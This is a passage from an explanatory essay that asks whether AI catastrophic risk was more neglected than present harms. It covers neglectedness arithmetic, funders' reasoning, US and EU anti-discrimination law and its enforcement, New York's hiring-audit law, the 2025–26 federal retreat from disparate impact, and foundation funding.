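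Suppose one field receives $50 million a year and another receives $1 billion. An extra $1 million raises the smaller budget by 2 per cent and the larger by 0.1 per cent. Suppose also that solving 1 per cent of either problem would do 10,000 units of good, and that each 1 per cent increase in funding solves 0.01 per cent of either problem. The extra million then does 2 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 200 units of good in the smaller field and 0.1 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 10 units in the larger, a twentyfold difference due entirely to neglectedness.

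The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Good done in the smaller field | Good done in the larger field |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scale and tractability | 200 | 10 |
| The larger field's problem has 40 times the scale | 200 | 400 |
| The smaller field's problem is 50 times less tractable | 4 | 10 |
| The smaller field has grown to $500 million | 20 | 10 |

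A 40- or 50-fold difference in tractability between problems is plausible. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* estimates that tractability varies by two or three orders of magnitude, so it can outweigh a twentyfold difference in neglectedness on its own. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten, so a twentyfold difference is worth about 2.6 points. It considers a total gap of three points or fewer a close call, and wants a gap of four points, or a hundredfold difference, before it is reasonably confident that one problem is the better choice. By that standard, a twentyfold difference in neglectedness would leave the choice close even if the problems were otherwise equal. Even so, *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight.

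The example also assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that every doubling of a field's budget solves the same additional share of the problem. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) expresses this as *X* = *a* log *W*, where *X* is progress on a problem, *W* is the work already going into it and *a* is a constant related to how easy it is. With natural logarithms, a little extra work produces progress at a rate of *a*/*W*, so for the same *a*, it produces twenty times as much progress in a field with a twentieth of the existing work. If returns were linear, the thousandth million would produce as much progress as the first, and there would be no reason to prefer the field with less funding.

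80,000 Hours thinks logarithmic returns are the norm, though it allows that returns might increase at very small scales. Legislation may be another exception. A bill with the support of 45 out of 100 senators fails, just as a bill with no support does, so an extra staffer on a privacy bill just short of a majority could achieve far more than the first staffer on a subject no senator has heard of.

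### The argument behind the reply

Written out in full, the safety advocates' reply goes like this:

1. Present harms already had laws, agencies and foundation money.
2. Catastrophic risk had almost none of these.
3. An extra dollar or worker does the most good where there is least already.
4. So it was right to add staff who work on catastrophic risk.

Advocates usually make only part of this argument at a time. *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues* is an online essay that collects the standard answers to critics. One answer is "We already have laws for current harms", which the essay contrasts with how few regulations deal with threats of extinction. The essay then gives reasons why the critics may be right, beginning with people's limited attention. The UK government used much the same contrast in regulation to defend the agenda of its 2023 summit.

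Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA at least had procedures for hearing such warnings, although they did not work. For AI catastrophe, Price writes in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), "we do not yet have institutions to do the job".

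People asked Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, to stop talking about catastrophe because it would "suck all the air out of the room". Like other advocates, he replied with a comparison to climate campaigners. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he also argues that society still doesn't take the extreme risks seriously enough, but he says that severe threats to democracy and human rights deserve much more attention too. His claim that catastrophic risk is neglected therefore doesn't imply that present harms have received enough attention.

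### Why Coefficient Giving chose worst-case risks

The funder's reasons predate its work on AI. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) argued that governments and companies may have too little incentive to deal with unlikely, highly uncertain disasters whose harms everyone would share. Its researchers found only a few small organisations working on such risks in general, with a few million dollars a year between them. They knew of no reliable estimate of the overall risk and acknowledged that they had little idea how far extra money would reduce it. They could therefore roughly estimate neglectedness, but could do little more than guess at scale and tractability.

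Open Philanthropy, which later became Coefficient Giving, started funding AI safety in 2015. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, written before that change, Berger and Oehlsen say the organization focuses on catastrophic misuse and loss of control because the stakes are highest there. They add that companies have fairly weak commercial reasons to invest in safety, and that few philanthropists were in the field when Open Philanthropy entered it. They also point out that climate science has tens of thousands of researchers and nuclear safety has decades of institutional knowledge, while AI safety has nothing comparable.

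80,000 Hours warns that neglect is a good sign only when other people neglect a problem for bad reasons. Weak commercial incentives seem to be one such reason, and they can affect both catastrophic risks and present harms. A danger may threaten everyone, yet nobody makes money by preventing it. Similarly, biased tenant-screening software harms rejected applicants, but landlords are the ones who buy it, so the developer may have little commercial reason to fix it. Weak incentives are a reason for philanthropy in both cases, so the choice between them depends on the size of the stakes.

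Berger and Oehlsen want to help a neglected field, but they also write that they "often feel that proposed regulation targeting smaller-scale harms is overly restrictive", and that they are typically sceptical of rules they don't expect to do much about the worst risks. The neglectedness argument doesn't support either view. A law against deepfake fraud might be worth passing even if many people already work on fraud. These remarks give critics a better reason than the funder's wealth to care who pays for congressional fellows, though they don't show that any Horizon fellow shares these views or acted on them in a Senate office.

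### Neglect does not make a problem real

The formula multiplies neglectedness by scale and tractability, so working on a neglected problem has no value if either of those is zero. For example, almost nobody works on stopping the Moon from falling into the sea, but adding people would do no good. In their Noema essay, Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario". If they are right, it matters little that few people work on preventing it.

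*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published by the research group fast.ai, accepts that the probability of a rogue AI may have risen but argues that other AI risks are as important and much more urgent. The formula has no separate term for urgency. But the essay also argues that people using AI could do any harm a rogue system might, and are far more likely to do it at a much earlier stage. This is a reason to doubt that loss of control should take priority, and if anything it strengthens the case for work on misuse.

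Price answers with a rule he calls "big bang, low bar", which says that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance means eight. "Extremely unlikely" could describe either, so critics who want to set the risk aside need to explain why the chance is closer to one in a billion. Price suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude guide to the most risk anyone should accept.

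Price is right that the critics have a heavy burden of proof here. An obvious objection is that someone could use the rule to block any technology by imagining a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and that in practice the rule must rely on the expertise of whoever is raising the alarm. But experts disagree about AI, and the rule only determines when a risk deserves attention, not how many Senate staff should work on it. Price also wants a single community to work on both present and future risks.

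Tractability is a more awkward problem for safety advocates. Open Philanthropy, one of their main funders, focused on AI that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2020, Luke Muehlhauser wrote in its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that relatively few people in AI governance shared that focus. He thought this was understandable, because the issues were speculative, lay beyond most people's planning horizon and might be impossible to do anything about until later. Some of these are good reasons to neglect a problem, at least for a while.

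Bengio argues against waiting because nobody knows when AI will match human experts at almost all intellectual work, while laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up. This is a strong reason to start early, and AI's progress since 2020 has greatly weakened the excuse that the risk is too distant to plan for. But his argument doesn't settle which policies to pursue.

Muehlhauser also worried that work on AI policy could make things worse. He wasn't sure, for example, whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He illustrated the cost of such uncertainty with two imaginary $1 million grants. Each has a 40 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good. If the other 60 per cent is a chance of doing nothing, the expected benefit is

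0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 units.

If there is instead a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm and a 40 per cent chance of doing nothing, the expected benefit is

0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 0 = 20 units.

Although success is twice as likely as harm, the chance of harm halves the grant's value. If harm is more likely than success, the tractability ratio becomes negative, and neglectedness multiplies the damage. Raji's objection to licensing matters most in this case. If licences would mainly entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, the lack of earlier work on licensing was no reason to fund it.

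### What counts as a resource

Advocates who say present harms were already covered are counting laws as a resource, like funding. That is reasonable only to the extent that someone enforces those laws and they apply to the harm in question. Murder, computer hacking and the possession of biological weapons were also illegal long before ChatGPT, and governments had public-health agencies and cybersecurity teams. An advocate who counts civil-rights law as a resource for addressing present harms has to count these as resources for addressing misuse. The list of existing laws and agencies would be much shorter for loss of control.

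80,000 Hours distinguishes direct effort, which people deliberately put into a problem, from indirect effort, which has another aim but still helps with the problem. It usually counts only direct effort under neglectedness and adjusts for indirect effort under tractability, because extra deliberate work adds less if others are already solving the problem by accident. General anti-discrimination law, for example, is indirect effort on biased hiring software. Likewise, a company that makes its chatbot follow instructions more reliably to sell it may also reduce the risk of loss of control. Richards and colleagues expect a good deal of indirect effort on existential risk, since they think researchers can reduce that risk by working on tangible problems, without making extinction a priority.

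How broadly someone defines the two problems can also decide which looks more neglected. Narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones, as malaria does compared with global health as a whole. Comparing a small field called "AI safety" with all spending on privacy, fraud and discrimination makes safety look extremely neglected. But an opponent could pick an equally narrow present harm, such as faulty software that cuts off disability benefits in one state, and find almost no one working on it.

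A worse error is to define the problem broadly when measuring its scale and narrowly when counting the resources spent on it. For example, an advocate might count every death from an AI-assisted pandemic towards scale but count only grants labelled "AI safety" as resources, leaving out everything governments spend on preventing pandemics. 80,000 Hours warns that scale and neglectedness have to refer to the same problem. The mistake is easy to make in the extinction debate because people switch so freely between "AI", "catastrophe" and "loss of control".

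### Where the extra staff came from

The formula gives the value of adding a dollar or an hour. It leaves out any loss elsewhere, which is what the displacement charge is about. Suppose a fellow does *H* hours of work on catastrophic risk, and the host office drops *D* hours of work on present harms as a result. If *c* and *p* are the values of an hour on each, the net benefit is

*cH* − *pD*

An advocate who thinks *c* is twenty times *p* will approve of the fellow unless the office drops more than twenty hours for every hour the fellow adds. A critic who thinks *c* is close to zero will count almost any lost hour as a net loss. The two could agree on how much work was displaced and still disagree about whether it mattered.

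An advocate can use neglectedness to excuse displacement, but not to show that there wasn't any. That requires a separate claim about what would have happened otherwise. *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, a 2021 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, makes such a claim about money. Alexander was answering the economist Daron Acemoglu, who wanted less worry about superintelligence and more about AI's current effects. Alexander pointed out that funding for long-term AI risk came from people like Elon Musk and groups like the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk. If they stopped giving to AI safety, he thought, the fund would probably turn to nuclear war or pandemics and Musk to another project of his own, rather than to work on algorithmic bias.

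This is a plausible guess about donors' motives. Berger and Oehlsen's scepticism about rules for smaller harms supports it, because a funder with those views would be unlikely to spend the same money lobbying for such rules. But it doesn't address Venkatasubramanian's worry about Congress, because foundation funding doesn't give senators more time.

### Small in money, strong in Congress

The worked example compares whole fields, as a donor choosing between causes might, but the critics were complaining about Washington, where total spending is a poor guide to influence. Muehlhauser's own essay contains a good example from 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force, for which Ash Carter and others wrote a report on keeping those weapons secure. Carnegie's president arranged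 for them to present the findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn recalled that the report had an "astounding effect" and that the senators built a consensus within three or four weeks. Carter then helped draft the law that provided hundreds of millions of dollars to secure and dismantle the weapons.

Muehlhauser told the story to show how much good technology policy can do, and added that he wasn't comparing AI with loose nuclear weapons. The story also shows why the small size of the catastrophic risk field might not reassure a critic. A few experts who know the right senators can matter more than a much larger budget elsewhere, especially in an institution where very few offices have their own AI specialist.

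The relevant comparison for a congressional fellowship is between the numbers of people already working on each subject in Congress, including lobbyists and outside advisers. Catastrophic risk might have been badly neglected worldwide but well staffed in the three or four offices that mattered most for AI legislation. A donor would then have had a reason to fund more research on catastrophic risk, but a weaker reason to send those offices another fellow. However, agencies outside Congress dealt with present harms, so counting only congressional staff would be unfair to AI safety advocates.

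80,000 Hours says that an individual can look for the most useful place to add effort, while a large group that covers many problems should divide its people among them. Congress is much more like such a group. Under logarithmic returns, a body that controlled all the money would do the most good by funding each problem in proportion to its scale multiplied by its tractability. If the two invented fields were equal on both, they should split their combined $1.05 billion evenly, at $525 million each. If the smaller field's problem scored one-fortieth as much, it should get only about $26 million, so its existing $50 million would already be too much.

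If the smaller field's problem scored 40 times as much, it should get about 98 per cent of the money, so it could grow tenfold and still have far too little. Berger and Oehlsen make a similar claim when they say that many promising efforts on worst-case risks remain underfunded, even though philanthropic opportunities have grown. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) gives this claim some support. In an interview for that year's International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, Bengio said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and the article describes efforts to reduce the risks as failing to keep up.

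The argument that catastrophic risk is neglected changes as the field grows. In 2014 an advocate could point to a handful of tiny organisations and say that almost any serious risk deserved more. Now that the field has much more money, the argument depends mainly on how large and tractable the risk is, which critics already disputed.

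## Which laws and agencies already covered present harms?

Statutes and court records are public, so checking whether laws and agencies already covered present harms is much easier than estimating the odds of a catastrophe. Safety advocates were mostly right that statutes covered these harms, but their claims about enforcement were weaker, and since April 2025 the US government has abandoned much of that enforcement.

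### The old laws

Congress had not passed a general law on AI by 2023, and it still hasn't. But older laws on hiring, lending, housing and trade apply to a decision whether a manager or a program makes it.

| Law | What it covers | An AI use it covers | Main federal enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act (1914) | Unfair or deceptive business practices | False claims about an AI product | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
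| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (1964) | Job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin | Software that ranks CVs | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) |
| Fair Housing Act (1968) | Discrimination in renting, selling and financing homes | Tenant-screening scores | Housing and Justice departments |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (1970) | Accuracy and use of reports on consumers | Automated background checks | FTC and Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) |
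| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | Discrimination in lending | Credit-scoring models | CFPB and bank regulators |

Separate laws protect workers aged 40 or over and people with disabilities.

In April 2023 the heads of the CFPB, the EEOC, the FTC and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division declared that their existing powers cover automated systems. Their *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* (Chopra, Clarke et al.) also listed what the agencies had already done. The CFPB had told lenders that a model's complexity or novelty does not excuse breaking the law. The EEOC had explained how disability law applies to hiring software. The FTC had made companies destroy algorithms trained on data the companies should never have collected. A note at the end says that the statement creates no new rights and is not enforceable. This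 does little to weaken the safety advocates' case, because the agencies were describing powers they already had.

Much of the coverage depends on disparate impact, a doctrine that applies when a policy that looks neutral has a statistically significant effect on a protected group, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. The Supreme Court first recognised the doctrine in 1971, in a case about a power company that demanded diplomas and test scores for jobs that didn't need them. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991.

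Under Title VII, a rejected applicant must first show that a particular practice excludes one group more than another. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory method that the employer refused to adopt.

In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, describes a case that did not involve AI. A trucking company had turned away women because of a test it couldn't show was related to driving a truck, though many of them had already done the work successfully. The company settled with the EEOC in 2021 for $500,000.

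To spot a possible disparate impact, employers and investigators often use the four-fifths rule. Suppose that hiring software puts forward 30 per cent of the men who apply and 21 per cent of the women. The impact ratio is

0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70

which is below 0.8, so there is reason to look further. The ratio doesn't prove anything illegal, since the software might be measuring something the job requires.

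Disparate-impact discrimination doesn't require intent. For example, a program that learns from a company's past hires may mark applicants down for a career break, and so reject more women without anyone at the company noticing. Bradford Kelley, a lawyer quoted in Littler's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination*, noted that claims of intentional discrimination have historically been more common, but that discrimination by AI is more likely to take the form of disparate impact. So an advocate's claim that civil-rights law already covered biased AI is largely about this doctrine.

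### What enforcers did with them

The EEOC's first settlement over hiring software came in August 2023. iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, had set its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant found out by applying again with a later date of birth and getting an interview. The company paid $365,000. The software applied a simple age cutoff that a clerk could have applied by hand, so the case is weak evidence about whether the EEOC could have caught a model with a subtler bias.

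Black renters with housing vouchers sued SafeRent Solutions, arguing that its tenant scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by ignoring that a voucher pays much of the rent. In January 2023 the Justice Department told the court that the Fair Housing Act applies to such scores. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million and agreed to stop giving landlords its standard score for voucher holders unless outside experts had validated it.

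The FTC could also act against biased AI as an unfair business practice, without relying on a discrimination statute. In December 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. The chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

Privacy was the biggest gap in federal law, since Congress has never passed a general privacy act. Some states had filled part of it. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get consent before collecting scans of people's faces and lets individuals sue. Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle one such suit. Deepfakes were a newer problem, and in 2023 few laws dealt with them directly. The advocates' premise was therefore reasonably accurate for discrimination and ordinary fraud, overstated for privacy, and inaccurate for deepfakes.

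### Europe

Since 2018 the European Union's general privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, has given people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. They can also act quickly. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month, until OpenAI gave users more information and more control over their data.

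The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. Most of the draft's obligations fell on "high-risk" uses, such as analysing CVs, marking school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). EU legislators only later added rules for general-purpose models. So the first attempt at a comprehensive AI law was mostly about present harms. But the Act wasn't yet law in 2023, and its duties for high-risk systems still don't apply.

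### Who had the government jobs

Specialists in present harms held some of the best government jobs in AI, although Politico's 2023 investigation could leave the impression that the government's only AI specialists were people worried about catastrophe. In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The sociologist Alondra Nelson led the work, and Venkatasubramanian and another computer scientist, Sorelle Friedler, helped write it. The nonbinding Blueprint set out five principles, including protection from algorithmic discrimination and a right to a human alternative, and did not address extinction.

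In 2021, Lina Khan took on Meredith Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, all from the AI Now Institute, as advisers on AI at the FTC. Campos and Schiff also describe a wave of new jobs in responsible AI in government and industry.

These posts arguably carried more power than a fellowship in a senator's office, since an adviser to Khan worked for someone who could sue a company. But the posts were all in the executive branch, and the critics' complaint was mainly about Congress. A new president could also empty the posts in a day. People concerned with catastrophe held executive posts too. Jason Matheny, for example, held senior technology jobs at the White House in 2021 and 2022 before he took over RAND.

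### What covered catastrophic risk

Until Biden's 2023 executive order, an American company could train and release the most capable AI model in the world without telling the government about its dangers. No federal statute dealt with frontier models. In July 2023, seven companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their models for biological and cyber risks. The nearest thing to a dedicated regulator was a British taskforce that was a few months old and had no legal powers. It became the first AI safety institute in November 2023.

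Federal law already covered some kinds of misuse. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes hacking a federal crime, and the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 does the same for developing a biological weapon. American laboratories also need government approval to hold the most dangerous pathogens.

Title VII makes an employer legally responsible for the software it chooses. An employer is easy to find and has money and a reputation to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to check the software before using it. Laws against biological weapons, however, apply mainly to the people who make them. The threat of prison may not deter someone who is prepared to die, and it gives an AI company little reason to check whether its model would help someone make a weapon. Victims could sue the company for negligence, but a pandemic could easily cost more than any company is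 worth.

Criminal laws also assume a human wrongdoer, and there might not be one in a case of loss of control. The safety advocates' contrast was therefore real, though weaker for misuse.

### What one city's law achieved

Critics reply that a law protects people only if somebody enforces it. New York City provides unusually good evidence for this. In July 2023, it began enforcing Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Employers that use certain automated tools must pay for an independent audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

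*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students, acting as job seekers, searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audits (about 5 per cent) and 13 notices (about 3 per cent).

The other 95 per cent were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each company judges for itself whether its tool is covered, so two companies could use the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. A missing audit might mean that the employer has no such tool, thinks its tool isn't covered, or did the audit and didn't like the result. An outsider can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance" and regard it as a flaw in the law.

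The incentives also point the wrong way. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single continuing violation costs at most

365 × $1,500 = $547,500 a year.

But an employer that publishes a bad audit may be giving evidence to people who want to sue it for discrimination, which could cost far more. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a company could comply by posting an audit that showed a ratio of 0.3, though it might still be breaking federal law.

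Local Law 144 gave the city's consumer and worker protection department no power to look for violations, and gave job seekers no right to sue under it. Enforcement depended on complaints from applicants, who usually had no way of knowing that software had rejected them. The researchers knew of no complaints when they published.

State auditors later reached a similar conclusion. Their December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors reviewed the same 32 companies that the department had checked. They found at least 17 possible problems, while the department had found one, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The city has since promised more proactive enforcement.

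New York City's law was the first written specifically for this harm, and for two years it did very little. It is only one weak law in one city, and the Illinois law on face scans shows that a statute can work very well when victims can sue. Still, the critics are right that a list of statutes overstates how well people were protected from biased AI.

An existing statute makes a problem look less neglected, but it can also make the problem more tractable. A donor who wanted to reduce biased hiring in New York in 2024 already had a law to work with. A few investigators, or an amendment letting applicants sue, might have helped a great deal. For loss of control, there was no statute to enforce and little agreement on what one should require.

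### The federal retreat

Federal protection against present harms is much weaker in December 2026 than it was when advocates first made their argument. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which makes it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order can't repeal Title VII, but it directs every agency to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and the main civil-rights and consumer agencies to review their pending cases.

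The EEOC went furthest. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reported that an internal memo gave staff until the end of September 2025 to close nearly all pending charges that rested solely on disparate impact. The workers got letters telling them they could sue within 90 days of receiving the letter. The agency also took down its guidance on AI and disability, which its chair had cited in the 2023 joint statement. It has cut many of its statisticians and labour economists, whom Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) calls critical to building cases about unintentional discrimination by AI.

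In June 2026 the Justice Department published an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact violate the Constitution. Under the opinion, an employer only has to show that a hiring practice is reasonable or useful, or that it helps serve a valid business purpose. The person suing has to prove that the practice directly caused the disparity and identify a fairer method that would work equally well. In July the administration moved to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of employers report the make-up of their workforce every year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

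The agency still sues employers, but it has largely given up the kind of case that AI is most likely to produce. Littler (2026) counts about 97 lawsuits on substantive issues in the year to September 2026, roughly as many as the year before, though part of a longer decline.

In lending, the CFPB removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B in a rule that took effect in July 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most of them opposed the change. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A credit-scoring model rarely leaves such evidence, because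 it can disproportionately turn away Black borrowers even if its developers never wrote down an intent to do so.

Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims in court because the Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC and doesn't change the statute, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed a suit against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, to go ahead as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over. But a private plaintiff has to find out about the software, get the data and pay for statisticians. The EEOC could do this for people who would never manage it alone. Burrows also admits that disparate-impact law was only one of the few legal incentives for employers to check that their tools work, and never a complete answer to discriminatory AI.

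### Colorado and Brussels

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law on the use of AI in important decisions. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists jobs, health care, education and housing among the subjects the law covered. The law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and to tell the attorney general about any they could reasonably foresee.

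None of that will take effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and began pressing for changes almost immediately. The legislature failed twice to rewrite it, then postponed its start to the end of June 2026. Meanwhile, Elon Musk's xAI challenged the law as unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department joined the case. A federal court stayed enforcement in April 2026, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026).

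Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) reports that it takes effect in January 2027 and drops the duty of care. The new law is weaker but still applies to a wide range of consequential decisions. Senator Robert Rodriguez, one of its sponsors, also sponsored the law it replaced.

The EU has postponed its rules without repealing them. The high-risk provisions were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, an amending regulation published that July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that sorts CVs, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Other amendments are better news for people who work on present harms. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they ban some further kinds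 of AI and make it easier for companies to process personal data to detect bias.

### Who caused the cutbacks?

A critic might want to count these losses as evidence of displacement. The record gives other explanations for nearly all of them.

Trump argues in his order, which doesn't mention AI, that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to balance their workforce by race and stops them from hiring on merit. The legal argument behind the order is also much older than the dispute about AI safety. Justice Antonin Scalia questioned whether disparate-impact law was constitutional in 2009. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* traces the CFPB's rule to the same order. It's very hard to see how a biosecurity fellow in the Senate could have caused any of this, particularly under an administration that denounces the fellows' funders.

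In Colorado the pressure came from the governor, the federal government and the technology industry. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes fears that the law's requirements would deter companies from doing business in the state. In Europe the stated reason was partly that companies were still waiting for the technical standards that would tell them how to comply, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. A critic could fairly point out that the EU's duties for general-purpose models, including those on catastrophic risk, have applied since August 2025. But they were always due to start a year before the high-risk rules, and the code of practice they needed was nearly ready on time.

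Musk is an awkward case for safety advocates. He has warned about extinction for more than a decade, has given money to research on AI risk, and in 2024 supported California's bill on catastrophic harm from the largest models. Two years later his company, xAI, helped stop Colorado's law on discrimination. His record shows that someone can want strict rules on catastrophic harms and still fight rules on present ones. It doesn't show that concern about extinction displaced concern about discrimination, because xAI had its own commercial reasons to sue, and many companies whose owners never mention extinction also disliked the law.

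A better argument for the critics is that Congress didn't write enough protections into law earlier. Disparate impact has survived in employment law because Congress put it into the statute in 1991. In lending it rested largely on a regulation, which a new CFPB director could remove. The EEOC's guidance on AI was only a web page. If Congress had put these protections into statute in 2023 or 2024, Trump's appointees could have neglected them but couldn't have removed them. If talk of catastrophe took up the time Congress needed for such a bill, then displacement in 2023 did damage in 2026, even though nobody on the safety side wanted the cutbacks.

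Showing that catastrophic risk displaced present harms in Congress would require evidence that a bill on present harms was close to passing, and there isn't much. The American Privacy Rights Act came closest, and frontier AI played no visible part in its failure. Congress has passed no law on frontier models, but it did act on another present harm. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

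## Who funded each agenda, and how has that changed?

In their first reply, advocates also said that foundations were already paying for work on present harms, while hardly anyone was paying for work on catastrophic risk. This is harder to check than a claim about a statute, because foundations report pledges, multi-year grants and annual totals on different bases, and nobody seems to have published a yearly total for work on present harms. But the sums have changed so much since 2017 that even poor figures show roughly when the claim was true.

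### Foundations and present harms

One of the early programmes was the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center ran together. It received $26 million from 2017 through 2022, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023). That averages a little more than $4 million a year. The donors were LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the Knight and Hewlett foundations, and Luminate, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's group.

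Groups outside the universities had less money. Timnit Gebru started the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021 with $3.7 million from the MacArthur, Ford, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League had received at least $1.9 million from five foundations by July 2023. At that time, the Knight Foundation had just announced a $30 million institute at Georgetown University to advise policymakers on ethical technology.

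Present harms did have foundation money in 2023, but probably a good deal less than the "hundreds of millions" in donor commitments to ethical AI that an advocate could quote from the same article. The grants it itemises for studying or reducing harm total only about $65 million, and nearly half of that is for Knight's new institute. The largest sums in the article are for spreading AI. Eric and Wendy Schmidt, for example, had committed $125 million to AI research and another $148 million to help young scientists use AI in their work.

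On 1 November 2023, the day of Kamala Harris's speech in London, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla, Open Society and the Omidyar Network, said they were contributing more than $200 million to reduce AI's harms and promote its responsible use. Omidyar Network's announcement, *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023), gives no period for the spending and describes its examples as "ongoing work" that builds on years of investment. Mozilla Foundation (2023) spoke of grants "in the coming years", while Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* reported that some funders had already begun paying out. An outsider therefore can't tell how much of the $200 million was new or which years it covers.

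In October 2025, ten foundations, six of which had joined the 2023 pledge, made a larger pledge of $500 million over five years through an initiative called Humanity AI. Its members make grants in one or more of five areas: democracy, education, the humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. According to the MacArthur Foundation, which chairs the initiative with the Omidyar Network, the members make "aligned" grants from their own budgets, and Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a separate pooled fund.

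The pooled fund is the easiest funding to trace, and it is small so far. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes $8 million in awards and another $10 million for an open call. The AI Now Institute, Gebru's institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group in Washington, each got $500,000. Data & Society will lead a $3 million programme that begins with public discussions in libraries.

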